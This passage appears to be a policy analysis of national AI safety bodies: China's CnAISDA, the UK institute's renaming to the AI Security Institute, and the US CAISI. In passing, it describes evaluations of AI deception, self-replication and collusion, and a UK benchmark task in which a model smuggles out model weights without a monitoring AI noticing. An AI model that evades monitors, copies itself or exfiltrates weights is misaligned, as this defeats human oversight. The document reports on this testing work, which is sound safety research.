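CCID is an unusual member because it had played little part in international discussions of AI. It coordinates more than twenty organisations, including the China Semiconductor Industry Association, and does some work for the arms industry. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may handle administration or speak for industrial development among members who care more about safety.

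Tsinghua is the centre of the network. Academics in China often bring policy ideas to the country's leaders, and Tsinghua has both this access and long-standing foreign partnerships. Three people connected to the university did the most to give the association its standing.

Andrew Yao is the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, and Xi has sent him a public letter of praise. He also helps convene the International Dialogues on AI Safety, at which Chinese and Western scientists have warned of existential risk. He has been just as blunt inside China, saying of advanced AI at the 2024 World AI Conference in Shanghai that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated".

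Xue Lan, a policy scholar, heads the Institute for AI International Governance and advises the State Council, China's cabinet. He chaired the advisory body that published the 2021 ethical norms. He also co-wrote, with Yao and others, a *Science* article that warned of an irreversible loss of control over autonomous AI.

Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, became the association's public champion, although its website did not mention her. In an article for the *South China Morning Post* the day after the launch, she presented it as China's equivalent of the foreign institutes and said it had government support. She also defended open-source AI, in which Chinese companies are strong, against Yoshua Bengio's warning that releasing ever more powerful models openly could end in catastrophe. She argued that problems in open models are easier to find, even if the models may be easier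 to misuse.

Yao and Xue had been warning about AI for years, so the association's founding can only be new evidence about the officials who let them represent China, not about what Yao and Xue believe.

### The launch document in two languages

At its launch, CnAISDA circulated an "initiative" with six proposals, which Singer and colleagues reprint in English and Chinese. The association wants the United Nations to be the main forum for AI governance, with safety institutes sharing good practice and discussing common risks. It asks governments to stop terrorists and organised criminals from using AI and to fight disinformation. It also proposes shared standards, joint safety research and help for countries with less AI expertise.

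In the English version of one proposal, the association urges scientists and governments to agree on risks and "red lines", and to "set early warning thresholds" for systems that may pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humans". The Chinese version asks them to give early warning (进行预警) of such systems but does not mention thresholds. This may just be a loose translation, but the two versions would commit a government to different things. If governments agree on a threshold, observers can check whether a model has crossed it and whether anybody acted, which is much harder to do with a general promise to give warning. Both versions mention catastrophic and existential risk, so the association did not raise the subject only for foreign readers.

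The document also says that the international community should be able to curb the spread and operation of dangerous models. This is hard to reconcile with Fu's defence of open-source AI, because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded its weights. A government that took the proposal literally would eventually have to restrict some of its own companies' releases. The document doesn't address that conflict, and none of its six proposals sets a numerical threshold or a deadline for agreeing on one.

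### What the founding cost

CnAISDA received only a name and a mandate to represent China, the easiest things to give in the previous section's ranking of institutional changes. In June 2025 it seemed to have no staff, research teams or budget of its own, while the UK institute had started with £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff. In October, AI Frontiers reported that the association still lacked dedicated staff and its own budget, and was not yet set up to do significant research, testing or policy work. Its website was still only in English, so the site can hardly have been meant for Chinese companies or local officials.

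The founding also created no burden that would bother an insincere government but not a sincere one. The members that already tested models kept their independence, and no Chinese developer had to hand over a model or delay a release. In these respects, CnAISDA resembles the earlier example of an institute without a budget, which most governments would found whatever they thought about safety.

In founding CnAISDA, China accepted a format that the British and Americans had invented, although it usually prefers to discuss AI governance at the United Nations, where it has many allies among developing countries. It also risked the embarrassment of not being invited to the international network of institutes. DigiChina reports speculation that this risk had kept officials from announcing an institute in 2024. The founding suggests that Beijing valued contact with the foreign institutes enough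 to take the risk, but a government could value such contact highly without being especially afraid of AI.

The government also limited its exposure by keeping the relationship vague. At the launch, only the association and its supporters claimed official backing. An official first publicly confirmed this backing in July 2025, according to *Special Edition* (2025), a newsletter issue from Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation. Huo Fupeng, who directs a centre at the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, said the members had founded CnAISDA "with the support of the government". A month earlier, Singer and colleagues had guessed that this agency might be the sponsor. Huo's statement is consistent with their guess but doesn't prove it. The statement was also a weak tied-hands signal, because it made the association a little harder to disown,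 but he announced no money or powers.

### Two readings of the founding

China may have founded CnAISDA simply to get into international meetings. The association describes its job as representing China in talks with foreign institutes, and it chose to appear for the first time at a summit abroad, three months after the international network had met without China as a member. DigiChina read the February 2025 founding as a sign that China wanted "a seat at the international AI safety table", and Singer and colleagues also think the government supported the association mainly because it wanted to take part. The government's other priorities at home also fit this explanation. Soon after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, the country's leaders received its chief executive and pressed for faster adoption of AI.

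The association's subject is the first evidence of real official concern, because China let its representatives write about existential risk when it could easily have avoided the topic. By early 2025 the newer institutes were moving away from catastrophic risk. France and India had announced theirs in January without discussing whether advanced AI might be hard to control. China used the same network design and could have done the same while still having a counterpart to send to meetings. Its statements are therefore better evidence than they would be if it had needed them for admission. Still, they required almost no sacrifice, and they came from scientists who had long said the same things.

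Better evidence comes from the leadership. In January 2025 Ding Xuexiang, one of the Party's seven most senior leaders, told the World Economic Forum in Davos that unchecked competition in AI was a "gray rhino", a likely danger that people neglect. He compared safety to the brakes that let a driver go fast, as Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* reports. In April the Politburo, the Party's 24 top officials, held a study session on AI, only its second on the subject. The official summary warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. Later that year the government released a second version of its advisory AI Safety Governance Framework. It discusses catastrophic risks, including loss of control, in more depth than the first, according to an analysis by the Carnegie Endowment (2025).

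Singer and colleagues think the people behind CnAISDA may have influenced the leadership's thinking by April. The timing is consistent with this but doesn't prove it. Ding spoke before the association existed, so some concern had reached the leadership without it. Zheng Nanning, the scientist who briefed the Politburo in April, is from Xi'an Jiaotong University, which is not a member of the association. He later said publicly that AI systems in charge of their own training might develop beyond human control.

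Official concern also had limits. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, a major state-affiliated think tank accepted in a later report that very advanced AI could escape human control, but ranked the problem as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely to happen soon.

Both readings can be true, because the association's founders and sponsors may have had different motives. Yao and Xue wanted action on catastrophic risk, and officials wanted China to be present when other countries discussed it. An unfunded network gave each side something it wanted. But the two readings imply different next steps. If the government mainly wanted access, the association would keep holding meetings. If catastrophic risk had become a serious government concern, someone in China should have received the means to test frontier models and the authority to act on the results.

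### Commitments and tests in Shanghai, July 2025

Singer and colleagues had named the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025 as an early test of the association's influence at home. CnAISDA organised a plenary session at the conference, which was the association's first major public activity since Paris. The session was the first plenary or main forum at the conference to deal explicitly with safety. Yu Xiaohui, the head of CAICT, warned the audience that people could misuse advanced AI to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

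The session's most concrete result was a revised set of voluntary safety commitments. An industry alliance connected to CAICT had published the original set in December 2024, signed by 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent. It resembled the commitments developers from several countries had made at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Five commitments stayed the same, covering safety teams, testing, data security, infrastructure security and transparency about models. The sixth now included preventing risks in "frontier fields", which it did not define, and no longer mentioned AI agents or robots. A new seventh committed companies to international dialogue.

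The sources disagree about who signed. Concordia AI found five new companies on the commitments' website in addition to the original 17: Honor, Vivo, ZTE, Sangfor and Qi An-Xin. AI Frontiers reports that DeepSeek and some other important companies were missing from the second round. Both would be right if the website kept the earlier signatories on its list without asking them to sign again, but neither source says so. If DeepSeek did stay out, the association lost the developer of some of China's most capable models and gained five companies that mostly make phones, network equipment or security software.

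Even a complete list would be modest evidence. CAICT had collected 43 examples of how companies were carrying out the promises, but Concordia AI found them too general to show what any one company did. None of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them by October 2025, and compliance elsewhere was patchy.

At the same conference, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published something more substantial, a framework for managing severe risks from general-purpose models. It covers hacking, biological and chemical dangers, manipulation, and several ways people might lose control of an AI system, such as deception, self-replication, collusion between systems and AI research without human direction. The framework sets early-warning indicators for these dangers and, beyond them, red lines that a model should not cross. The two organizations then evaluated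 18 leading Chinese and foreign models against both.

This was close to what the English version of the Paris document had asked for. Chinese evaluators had previously paid little attention to strategic deception or to AI systems that do research on their own. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American AI company Anthropic, noted how similar the risks and methods had become to those in British and American tests. The laboratory also used Inspect, the UK institute's testing software. Publishing results for named models was riskier than making a promise, since some of those models came from Chinese companies.

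The laboratory deserves more credit for the framework than CnAISDA does. The laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, had proposed in 2024 that safety should advance in step with capability, with warning lines and red lines, and the framework developed that idea. A rival government could reasonably take the framework as evidence that a state-supported laboratory was working on catastrophic risk, but it would be wrong to conclude that the new association had acquired a testing department.

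### Activity in 2026

The association was still active a year later and operating in much the same way. On 18 July 2026, during that year's World AI Conference, it held a closed-door evening meeting in Shanghai on frontier AI safety and critical infrastructure. More than 70 people attended, including members of British and American delegations and science officials from foreign embassies, according to the Institute for AI International Governance's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026).

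The programme was more technical than the Paris launch. Yao described his Tsinghua team's progress in automating the evaluation of frontier models, and listed misuse, loss of control over long tasks and the erosion of human thinking as the main risks. A researcher from the Shanghai AI Laboratory presented a scale for rating the maturity of safety work. The research presented was the members' own. The Institute for AI International Governance again calls CnAISDA a "collaborative network", names the same eight founding institutions, and mentions no director, staff or budget. There is no public sign that the association had gained any of these, or the power to test a company's model.

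Testing continued to grow among the members. CAICT invited companies to register for its 2026 safety assessments, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), Paul Triolo, a technology analyst who attended the conference, argues that foreigners had been wrong to keep looking for a single Chinese institute. In his view, China was dividing the work, with laboratories in Shanghai building the testing tools and groups in Beijing deciding which risks to test for. If he is right, a rival can infer little about Chinese capacity from the association's lack of staff.

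Triolo also sees a weakness in this arrangement because the Shanghai AI Laboratory develops its own frontier models while it assesses other developers' models. He found little public evidence that it can demand a model from Alibaba or DeepSeek before release, or that its findings affect regulators' decisions. The British and American institutes cannot compel developers either, but they do not compete with the companies they test.

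The association's diplomatic role had also become less distinctive. In 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation, and Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* predicted that this body would replace CnAISDA as China's main channel for international work on AI safety. Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organization on 16 July 2026, two days before the association's evening meeting. The new organisation concentrates on training and infrastructure for developing countries and has no major Western democracy among its founders, so it has not taken over technical discussions with foreign institutes. But Xi personally backed it in his first keynote at the conference. The Center for International Security and Strategy's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial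 Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (2026) records that Beijing and Washington had also agreed in May to open a government dialogue on AI. This added an official channel alongside the unofficial contacts that are the field of Fu Ying, who leads the centre.

Observers disagreed about how far official concern had grown by then. Triolo described Xi's remarks on safety at the conference as groundbreaking. Alvin Wang Graylin, writing in the same collection, heard from people close to Chinese regulators that "safety" still mainly meant security and control of information. He found that AI companies mostly did not prioritize loss of control, though some safety institutions were paying it more attention. Weeks later, in September, China's AI regulator drew attention to loss of control and to biological risks from AI, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*, and a third version of the governance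 framework appeared. That month the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, called for a comprehensive system to prevent and control AI risks to be created quickly, as reported in China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026).

Chen's appeal came more than two years after the Third Plenum set a similar goal, which suggests that the system was still far from complete. It also came from a ministry with staff, money and legal powers. Concern about AI risk gained official standing in China between 2024 and 2026. The clearest evidence of this comes from the Politburo, the regulator and the security ministry, but that standing had not yet brought CnAISDA any resources.

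## Renaming an institute while keeping its work: the United Kingdom

When the British government took "safety" out of its institute's name in February 2025, the institute already had a budget and a team of testers, which CnAISDA lacked. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, promised that the institute's work would not change. The Fortune article *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* (Meyer 2025) gave nearly the opposite account. The institute's later research, spending and publications can show which account was right.

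### The announcement in Munich

Kyle announced the change on 14 February at the Munich Security Conference, an annual meeting of political leaders and defence officials. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference* (2025), he said the new name matched what most people would expect such an institute to do. He said its scientists were studying whether AI could help people make chemical and biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks, and how it "could undermine human control". They were not "looking into freedom of speech" or deciding what counts as bias.

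Kyle also announced a new criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office, the interior ministry, on subjects such as the use of AI to make images of child sexual abuse. The institute would join the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, part of the Ministry of Defence, in assessing "dual-use" scientific abilities, which can serve both harmless and harmful ends. Kyle also told the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country, open or closed. He said he could not discuss the results in public but would share them with Britain's allies.

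Kyle said in the government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* (2025), that the institute's work "won't change". The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, added that it had focused on security from the start.

In his Munich speech, Kyle said that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic" and "must be avoided at all costs". Officials left that risk out of the press release and listed only weapons, cyberattacks and crimes such as fraud. Journalists had the release first. Meyer's article originally appeared at 12:01 a.m. London time, hours before the speech, and he wrote that the institute no longer seemed to be focusing on AI "running amok". At the same minute, the regulatory news service MLex published *UK changes AI 'Safety' to 'Security' Institute with new cybercrime, CSAM remit* (2025), which described a broader remit that added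 fraud and child abuse material to the more existential risks. The two outlets therefore disagreed about whether the institute was still working on the worst risks.

Ten days later, Kyle restored loss of control to the official account in a letter to Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science committee. He warned that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them (Kyle 2025). He repeated this the same day in a written statement to Parliament, *AI Security Institute* (Kyle 2025), and said the new name reflected priorities that the team had "always focussed on".

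"Always" was an exaggeration, since the institute's 2023 founding paper listed biased outputs among the effects on society it would test. Meyer points out that the institute had since invited grant applications on such subjects. Bias was the only topic Kyle clearly removed from the remit, while organised crime and fraud became much more prominent.

### What the institute studied after the renaming

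Work on loss of control grew. In a March 2025 blog post, a few weeks after the speech, the AI Security Institute advertised jobs in two teams devoted to it. One team works on alignment, getting AI systems to behave as their developers intend, and the other on control, keeping a system in check even if it does not behave that way. The first grant programme under the new name opened on 5 March. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which then ran the institute, announced in *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund* that human oversight of autonomous systems was one of the programme's priorities.

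The fullest evidence is the AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda*, which techUK (2025), a trade association, dates to 6 May 2025. The agenda has six risk areas: cyber misuse, dual-use science, criminal misuse, autonomous systems, societal resilience and human influence. The autonomous systems section covers models that might "permanently circumvent human control". The founding paper had committed the institute to testing whether a model could copy itself without human help, and by May 2025 the institute had built a 50-task benchmark for this. In one task, the model must smuggle out model weights while doing a legitimate job, without a second AI system detecting this.

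The alignment team published its own plan, *UK AISI's Alignment Team*, at about the same time. The team wrote that no known technique would be reliable for systems beyond artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work. It proposed to sketch safety cases, find the gaps in their arguments, and turn those gaps into well-defined problems for researchers in established fields such as theoretical computer science. Early in 2026 the AI Security Institute was recruiting for a new team to study how AI agents might cause harm, and gave loss of control as an example of a poorly understood risk.

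The institute also did new work on crime. With government partners, it wrote requests for help with crimes, such as embezzling money without alerting auditors. It reworded each request in many ways, put the versions to several models, and had another model grade each answer as a refusal, slight help or substantial help. Each test was a single text question and answer, and the tests measured a model's willingness to help more than the damage its help could do.

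Meyer also wrote that the institute would no longer watch for risks to society, which turned out to be mostly wrong. The human influence programme covers manipulation and deception by AI, and the societal resilience programme covers the effects of AI systems as they spread through the economy. The agenda does not list bias as a research area. Kyle's promise proved accurate for the risks that matter most to a foreign government worried about catastrophe, but it was misleading about bias from the beginning.

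### Money, staff and access to models

Several of the figures below come from government documents, including DSIT's annual report (2026), which covers the year to 31 March 2026, and HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026), which is the source of the last figure. The amount awarded in the June 2025 Spending Review, the government's multi-year budget, is from Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. The annual budget is from Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion article of September 2026.

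| Date | Figure | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| March 2025 | £5 million for research grants of up to £200,000 each | DSIT |
| June 2025 | £240 million for the institute | Civil Service World |
| February 2026 | 60 alignment projects, in a programme worth £27 million including partners' money | AI Security Institute (2026) |
| March 2026 | More than 30 advanced models tested and more than 100 technical staff | DSIT |
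| September 2026 | Annual budget of about £66 million | Mint |
| October 2026 | An additional £120 million | HM Treasury |

The institute began with about £50 million a year, so £66 million is an increase of roughly a third before adjusting for inflation. Staff numbers are harder to compare because Singer and colleagues counted more than 100 full-time staff at the start, while DSIT's later figure covers only technical staff. DSIT says the team had grown, but the amount of growth can't be calculated from these two figures.

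The institute's £240 million was 12 percent of a £2 billion settlement for the AI Opportunities Action Plan, the government's programme for building AI infrastructure and spreading the use of AI. The same settlement provided up to £500 million for a Sovereign AI Unit to support British AI companies. The government was therefore funding safety research as part of a growth plan.

The institute kept its access to unreleased models. DSIT reports access agreements with the major frontier developers, and an AFP story in October 2026, The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, describes the institute as testing the most powerful models before release. But this testing may now come late. The institute's two directors wrote to the prime minister on 29 November 2026 about AI systems that do AI research. They warned that companies increasingly use their strongest models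 internally for months before releasing them, and may never release some, according to a summary of the letter by Inc. Russia (2026). The directors also acknowledged that many of their figures on automated research were the companies' own estimates. An institute that relies on voluntary access can learn about new abilities months after the developers do, even if it keeps all its agreements.

It also published more than Kyle's speech had suggested it would. It released a first *Frontier AI Trends Report* in the year to March 2026, and ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports one of its main findings. The institute had estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete on its own was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to under five months. Such trends are useful to outsiders but less revealing than complete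 results for each model. The institute said in its research agenda that it could not publish all its methods, and it left its work on dual-use science out of the agenda altogether.

### A second reorganisation in 2026

Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026 and abolished DSIT almost immediately. Responsibility for the institute would move to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister, according to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes*. This was arguably a promotion, since the institute's influence depends on ministers paying attention. The reorganisation also brought risks. Lionel Tarassenko, a member of the Lords, expected the transition to take a year, which he equated with "three generations of frontier AI models", according to Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans*. Hogarth warned that civil servants leave when governments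 reorganise at random, according to Raconteur's *Does Burnham's AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?*.

Jade Leung, who had helped build the institute's research programme, gave up her full-time post as its chief technology officer at the end of September. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) attributes this to personal circumstances and says she would stay on as vice-chair. An observer who counted only departures could easily have mistaken her move for a downgrading of the institute.

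Nearly two years after losing "safety" from its name, however, the institute was advising the prime minister on the most catastrophic risk in its remit. The government announced the extra £120 million in October, and Burnham asked the institute to publish its directors' letter. The directors wrote that "current safety techniques have significant limitations", quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. In 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, Burnham promised to put human control of AI at the top of the agenda when Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and offered the institute's expertise to other countries.

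### Three possible motives

Kyle's explanation was that the institute should have a narrower remit that the public would recognise. This is plausible because deciding whether a model's answers are biased involves political judgments that a chemistry or hacking test mostly avoids. A team that makes those judgments invites accusations of censorship, so dropping the work on bias could protect the rest. The explanation also fits the later record well, because the institute kept nearly everything else.

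Meyer suspected that Britain was falling into line with Donald Trump, who had returned to the White House in January and rescinded Joe Biden's order on AI safeguards. The timing supports him, since Britain and the United States had both declined to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit three days before Kyle spoke. The British government cited national security and concerns about "global governance", while many observers thought the Americans objected to the declaration's language on inclusion. At the same summit, Vice President JD Vance said he had not come to talk about AI safety. A minister who wanted to get on with the new administration had an obvious reason to drop both bias and the word "safety".

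But Kyle did not adopt Vance's position. He told an audience of Western security officials that loss of control had to be avoided at all costs, which he did not need to say if he only wanted to please Washington. He may have been trying to keep the institute's work acceptable to an administration that could influence the American companies it depends on for access. If so, the first two motives are hard to separate, because a remit that left out bias would be easier to defend in both Washington and London. WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that by November 2026 Burnham was calling for the kind of international guardrails that Trump had dismissed. But Burnham was not prime minister in 2025, so his position reveals little about what Kyle wanted then.

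The third motive, economic growth, is the best documented. Officials put it in the title of the press release, which also announced an agreement with Anthropic, an American AI company, to explore using its models in public services. Kyle argued that businesses would adopt AI only if they trusted it, and told his audience that testing was "not a barrier to market access". Growth explains how the government presented the change better than it explains what changed. The government could have pursued the same growth plan under the old name, and the plan did not require it to stop testing for bias.

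The narrower remit therefore best explains the changes, and relations with Washington best explain their timing. The government kept its work on catastrophic risk, which none of the three motives required it to give up.

### The critics and the government's reply

Critics objected to what the institute was losing and to whom it was associating with. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research institute in London, told Meyer that the government seemed to be signalling that it "no longer sees bias and discrimination as a priority concern". He thought a narrower approach could leave many harms unaddressed, including some that ministers had promised the institute would tackle.

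When Meyer published his article, the government had not told him who would take over the work on bias. Kyle later told Onwurah in his letter that his department would deal with it through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which funds ways of reducing discrimination by AI systems, and through its work on AI assurance, which is meant to help organisations adopt AI safely. That division of labour is reasonable, but it only partly answers Birtwistle, because a grant competition and advice for adopters do not replace a team that can examine a frontier model before its release.

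The AI Now Institute, an American research organisation critical of the technology industry, worried about the turn towards defence. In its statement, its chief AI scientist, Khlaaf (2025), welcomed the possibility that the British institute would investigate the military use of frontier models, which can have security flaws and leak sensitive training data. But she warned against "piecemeal or superficial scrutiny" that would clear such systems for use too early, and wanted evaluators "insulated from industry partnerships".

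The institute's public findings have been more critical of the models than Khlaaf feared. Kyle said in Munich that every model it had tested was vulnerable to attempts to get around its safeguards, and the directors' letter of 2026 was blunter. Tests of military systems are harder to judge because the results are mostly secret. Khlaaf's point about independence has become stronger. In October 2026 the government announced a separate AI Biosecurity Lab, to which OpenAI and Anthropic would contribute up to £200 million in credits for using their models. The government thus accepts large favours from companies that its institute is supposed to examine critically. This gives ministers a reason to dislike damaging findings, though it does not prove that any finding has been softened.

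### What a foreign government could infer

A foreign official who had only the press release on 14 February 2025 could have concluded that Britain was becoming less interested in the risk of loss of control over AI, but one who waited for the speech had little reason to think so. The new name was almost worthless as evidence. The removal of bias from the institute's remit was informative about the government's interest in discrimination, but hardly at all about its interest in catastrophic risks. For an official in Beijing, the sentence about sharing results with allies was probably the most useful, because it suggested that China would not receive them. Nobody outside could yet tell whether the criminal misuse team would take people and money from other research.

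A year later, that official could have known much more. By then the government had renewed the institute's funding, published a research agenda that included loss of control, and paid for outside work on alignment. This suggested that the government was still interested in the work, since it could have quietly let it lapse.

The earlier example, extended with invented numbers, shows how much this evidence might matter. An analyst who started with a 0.30 probability that the government gave safety high priority, and who treated the renaming as bad news, would have dropped to 0.18. If a high-priority government then had a 0.80 chance of funding and expanding this work, and a low-priority government a 0.30 chance, seeing it happen would raise her estimate to 0.36, higher than before the renaming. But if a low-priority government had a 0.60 chance of doing the same, because it wanted a prestigious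 research centre and public trust in AI, her estimate would reach only 0.22. Britain's growth plan makes the second assumption hard to dismiss. By February 2026 she could be confident that the renaming had not ended the work on catastrophic risk, but much less confident about how the government would choose between safety and growth if the two clearly conflicted.

Giving the institute legal power over developers would be better evidence on that question. In October 2025 a member of the Lords asked whether ministers would give it binding regulatory functions. In her answer, *AI Security Institute* (Lloyd 2025), the government's spokeswoman described its job as "rigorous, scientific research". Thirteen months later, Burnham warned of a dangerous tipping point, but he was still asking companies to be transparent and offering them the institute's help in evaluating their models.

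## Renaming an institute and changing its task: the United States in June 2025

On 3 June 2025, less than four months after Peter Kyle renamed the UK institute, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the American one the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Kyle had promised that the UK institute's work would stay the same, but Lutnick announced a reform and gave the US institute six tasks. Some continued its existing work, and others concerned foreign competitors. A rival government could learn much more from these tasks than from the removal of the word "safety".

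### Lutnick's statement, clause by clause

In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". The US institute had never had the power to limit anyone, so the promise changed no company's legal position. He was probably criticizing Joe Biden's wider AI policy, including the order requiring developers to share safety test results, which Trump had already rescinded.

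Lutnick also wanted CAISI to "evaluate and enhance U.S. innovation". Those two jobs can conflict, because an office that promotes American models has a reason to play down their faults. He made CAISI the industry's main government contact for testing commercial AI, which may encourage companies to cooperate but also brings the office closer to those it tests.

The six tasks mix old work with new.

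| Subject | What continued | What Lutnick added or stressed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Guidelines | Measuring AI systems and helping industry write voluntary standards | Security as the aim |
| Testing | Voluntary agreements with developers, and tests for dangerous abilities | A focus on "demonstrable risks" |
| Capabilities | Assessing American models | Assessing adversaries' models, the adoption of foreign AI and the state of international competition |
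| Vulnerabilities | Looking for security flaws | Looking for backdoors and "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' models |
| Coordination | Working with the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security | The intelligence agencies and the White House science office as named partners |
| Representation | Dealing with foreign governments | Resisting their regulation of American technology and ensuring US "dominance" of AI standards |

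The renamed institute kept most of the testing that a foreign government worried about catastrophe would want. OpenAI and Anthropic had already agreed to work with the old institute on safety evaluations, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute*, and Lutnick continued to rely on voluntary agreements for access to models. He named cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as the risks to test for, much the same dangers Kyle had named in Munich.

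But Lutnick's word "demonstrable" could exclude many risks. Evaluators can already show whether a model helps someone attack a computer network, but loss of control mostly concerns future systems, so a sceptical official could call it speculative and refuse to fund the work. However, the phrase "such as" before the three risks leaves room for others, and some warning signs of lost control are testable, as the UK institute had shown with its benchmark for self-copying. Lutnick's wording therefore allowed CAISI to study loss of control but did not require it to.

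Most of the new work concerned foreign systems and foreign rules. CAISI was to look for backdoors (hidden behaviour that somebody who knows the trigger can set off), but only in adversaries' models. Lutnick did not name China, though few readers can have doubted that he meant it. He also listed the Bureau of Industry and Security among the offices that CAISI would work with. The bureau administers the American export controls that limit China's access to advanced chips, so a Chinese official had reason to notice. The clause on foreign regulation also applies to allies, including the European Union, which has a binding AI law.

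Lutnick did not announce any cuts, so they can only be inferred from what his statement leaves out. It uses "safety" only in the institute's old name, and it does not mention losing control of AI, harm to society, or joint work with other countries' institutes. Staff could have continued working on any of these, so the omissions are weaker evidence than an instruction to stop would have been. Still, Lutnick could have added a sentence about loss of control, as Kyle did in Munich, without giving anything up.

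A week later, NIST's managers described the reform more mildly. In slides for the agency's advisory committee, NIST (2025) presented CAISI as a contact point for industry that would stay inside NIST and keep working with its other laboratories. The slides did not mention adversaries, foreign regulation or dominance.

### The mission in 2024

The omissions are more noticeable when compared with the institute's earlier mission. The U.S. Department of Commerce based its May 2024 strategic vision for the institute on the principles that beneficial AI depends on safety and that safety depends on science. It also argued that "safety fosters innovation". Lutnick still referred to science and innovation but described government standards as having held innovators back.

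Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, had said in March 2024 that it would focus on reducing the risks of models and on watermarking, which marks AI-generated content so that people can identify it. Nextgov also notes that the institute was then talking to allied nations about letting companies compete on equal terms. Lutnick did not mention watermarking or allies.

The old institute was already part of an effort to keep China from setting the rules for AI. Gina Raimondo, Biden's commerce secretary, wanted "societies that uphold human rights, safety, and trust" to write those rules, and she almost certainly did not count China among them. But Raimondo wanted to write the rules with partners and treated safety as part of their purpose. Lutnick wanted American dominance of standards and fewer foreign rules for American companies.

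### One text, two messages

An observer in Beijing could conclude from Lutnick's statement that general AI safety had become a lower priority in Washington, because the institute's new name omitted "safety" and its new task omitted the wider risks. The observer could also conclude that the institute now worked partly against China. These conclusions rest on different clauses of the statement, and neither implies the other. A government can care about catastrophic risk and also want to know what a rival's models can do. Kyle, for example, had told the UK institute to test models from any country.

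The clause assigning CAISI to assess adversaries' models can change an analyst's estimate of US rivalry with China much more than her estimate of US concern for safety. Suppose, using invented numbers, that she starts with a probability of 0.30 that Washington gives safety high priority and 0.60 that it wants to use the institute against China. If a government that gives safety high priority would assign this task with a probability of 0.40 and one that gives it low priority with 0.50, her estimate for safety falls only to 0.26. If a government that wanted to use its institute against China would assign the task with a probability of 0.80 and any other government with 0.20, her estimate for rivalry rises to 0.86.

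Dropping the word "safety" from the name, by contrast, may lower her estimate for safety, as in the earlier example of a renaming, but it would hardly change her view of American hostility.

The two beliefs can still affect each other later. Once she thinks CAISI works against her country, she has a reason to distrust its findings, including sound ones about biological weapons. She may also discount an invitation to talk, which would weaken one of the few channels Washington has for persuading her that it does care about safety.

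Lutnick was mainly addressing American companies and voters, so in Jervis's terms the statement was closer to an index than a signal. The clause on adversaries may be an exception. Intelligence agencies can study foreign technology without announcing it, but Lutnick gave the job to an office that publishes its work, which made it likely that foreign buyers of Chinese models would hear the results.

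### New priorities or a safer name

A month after the renaming, Carvao (2025) argued that the new name was more than "bureaucratic housekeeping" and marked a turn from long-term risk reduction and public accountability towards innovation, speed and global competitiveness. The list of tasks supports this reading, since every reference to other countries concerns competition, security threats or resistance to their rules. But he wrote before CAISI had published any evaluation under its new mandate, so he could judge only the announcement.

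MeriTalk took the announcement to mean that the department would not abandon safety concerns, and Nextgov expected testing and guidance to continue, which they did. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a paper of January 2026, cites accounts by Anthropic and OpenAI of their work with CAISI and the UK institute. NIST records later work that any safety institute might do, such as a study of how organisations monitor AI systems after release and an agreement to help the General Services Administration evaluate AI that federal agencies buy.

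The new name may also have protected the office. Trump was undoing Biden's AI policy, which made an office called the AI Safety Institute an obvious candidate for closure. The administration could more easily keep an office named for standards and innovation. This is conjecture, since no official is known to have given this as the reason for the change. Any protection was temporary, because the institute lost its leadership and stopped publishing in 2026, and the administration renamed it again.

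Carvao could still be right even though testing continued, because the same team can run the same tests for a different purpose. But the continued testing rules out the stronger claim that Lutnick closed a safety institute and opened a trade office in its place. CAISI's publications about Chinese models are the best evidence of what the new purpose meant in practice.

### DeepSeek and the first evaluation

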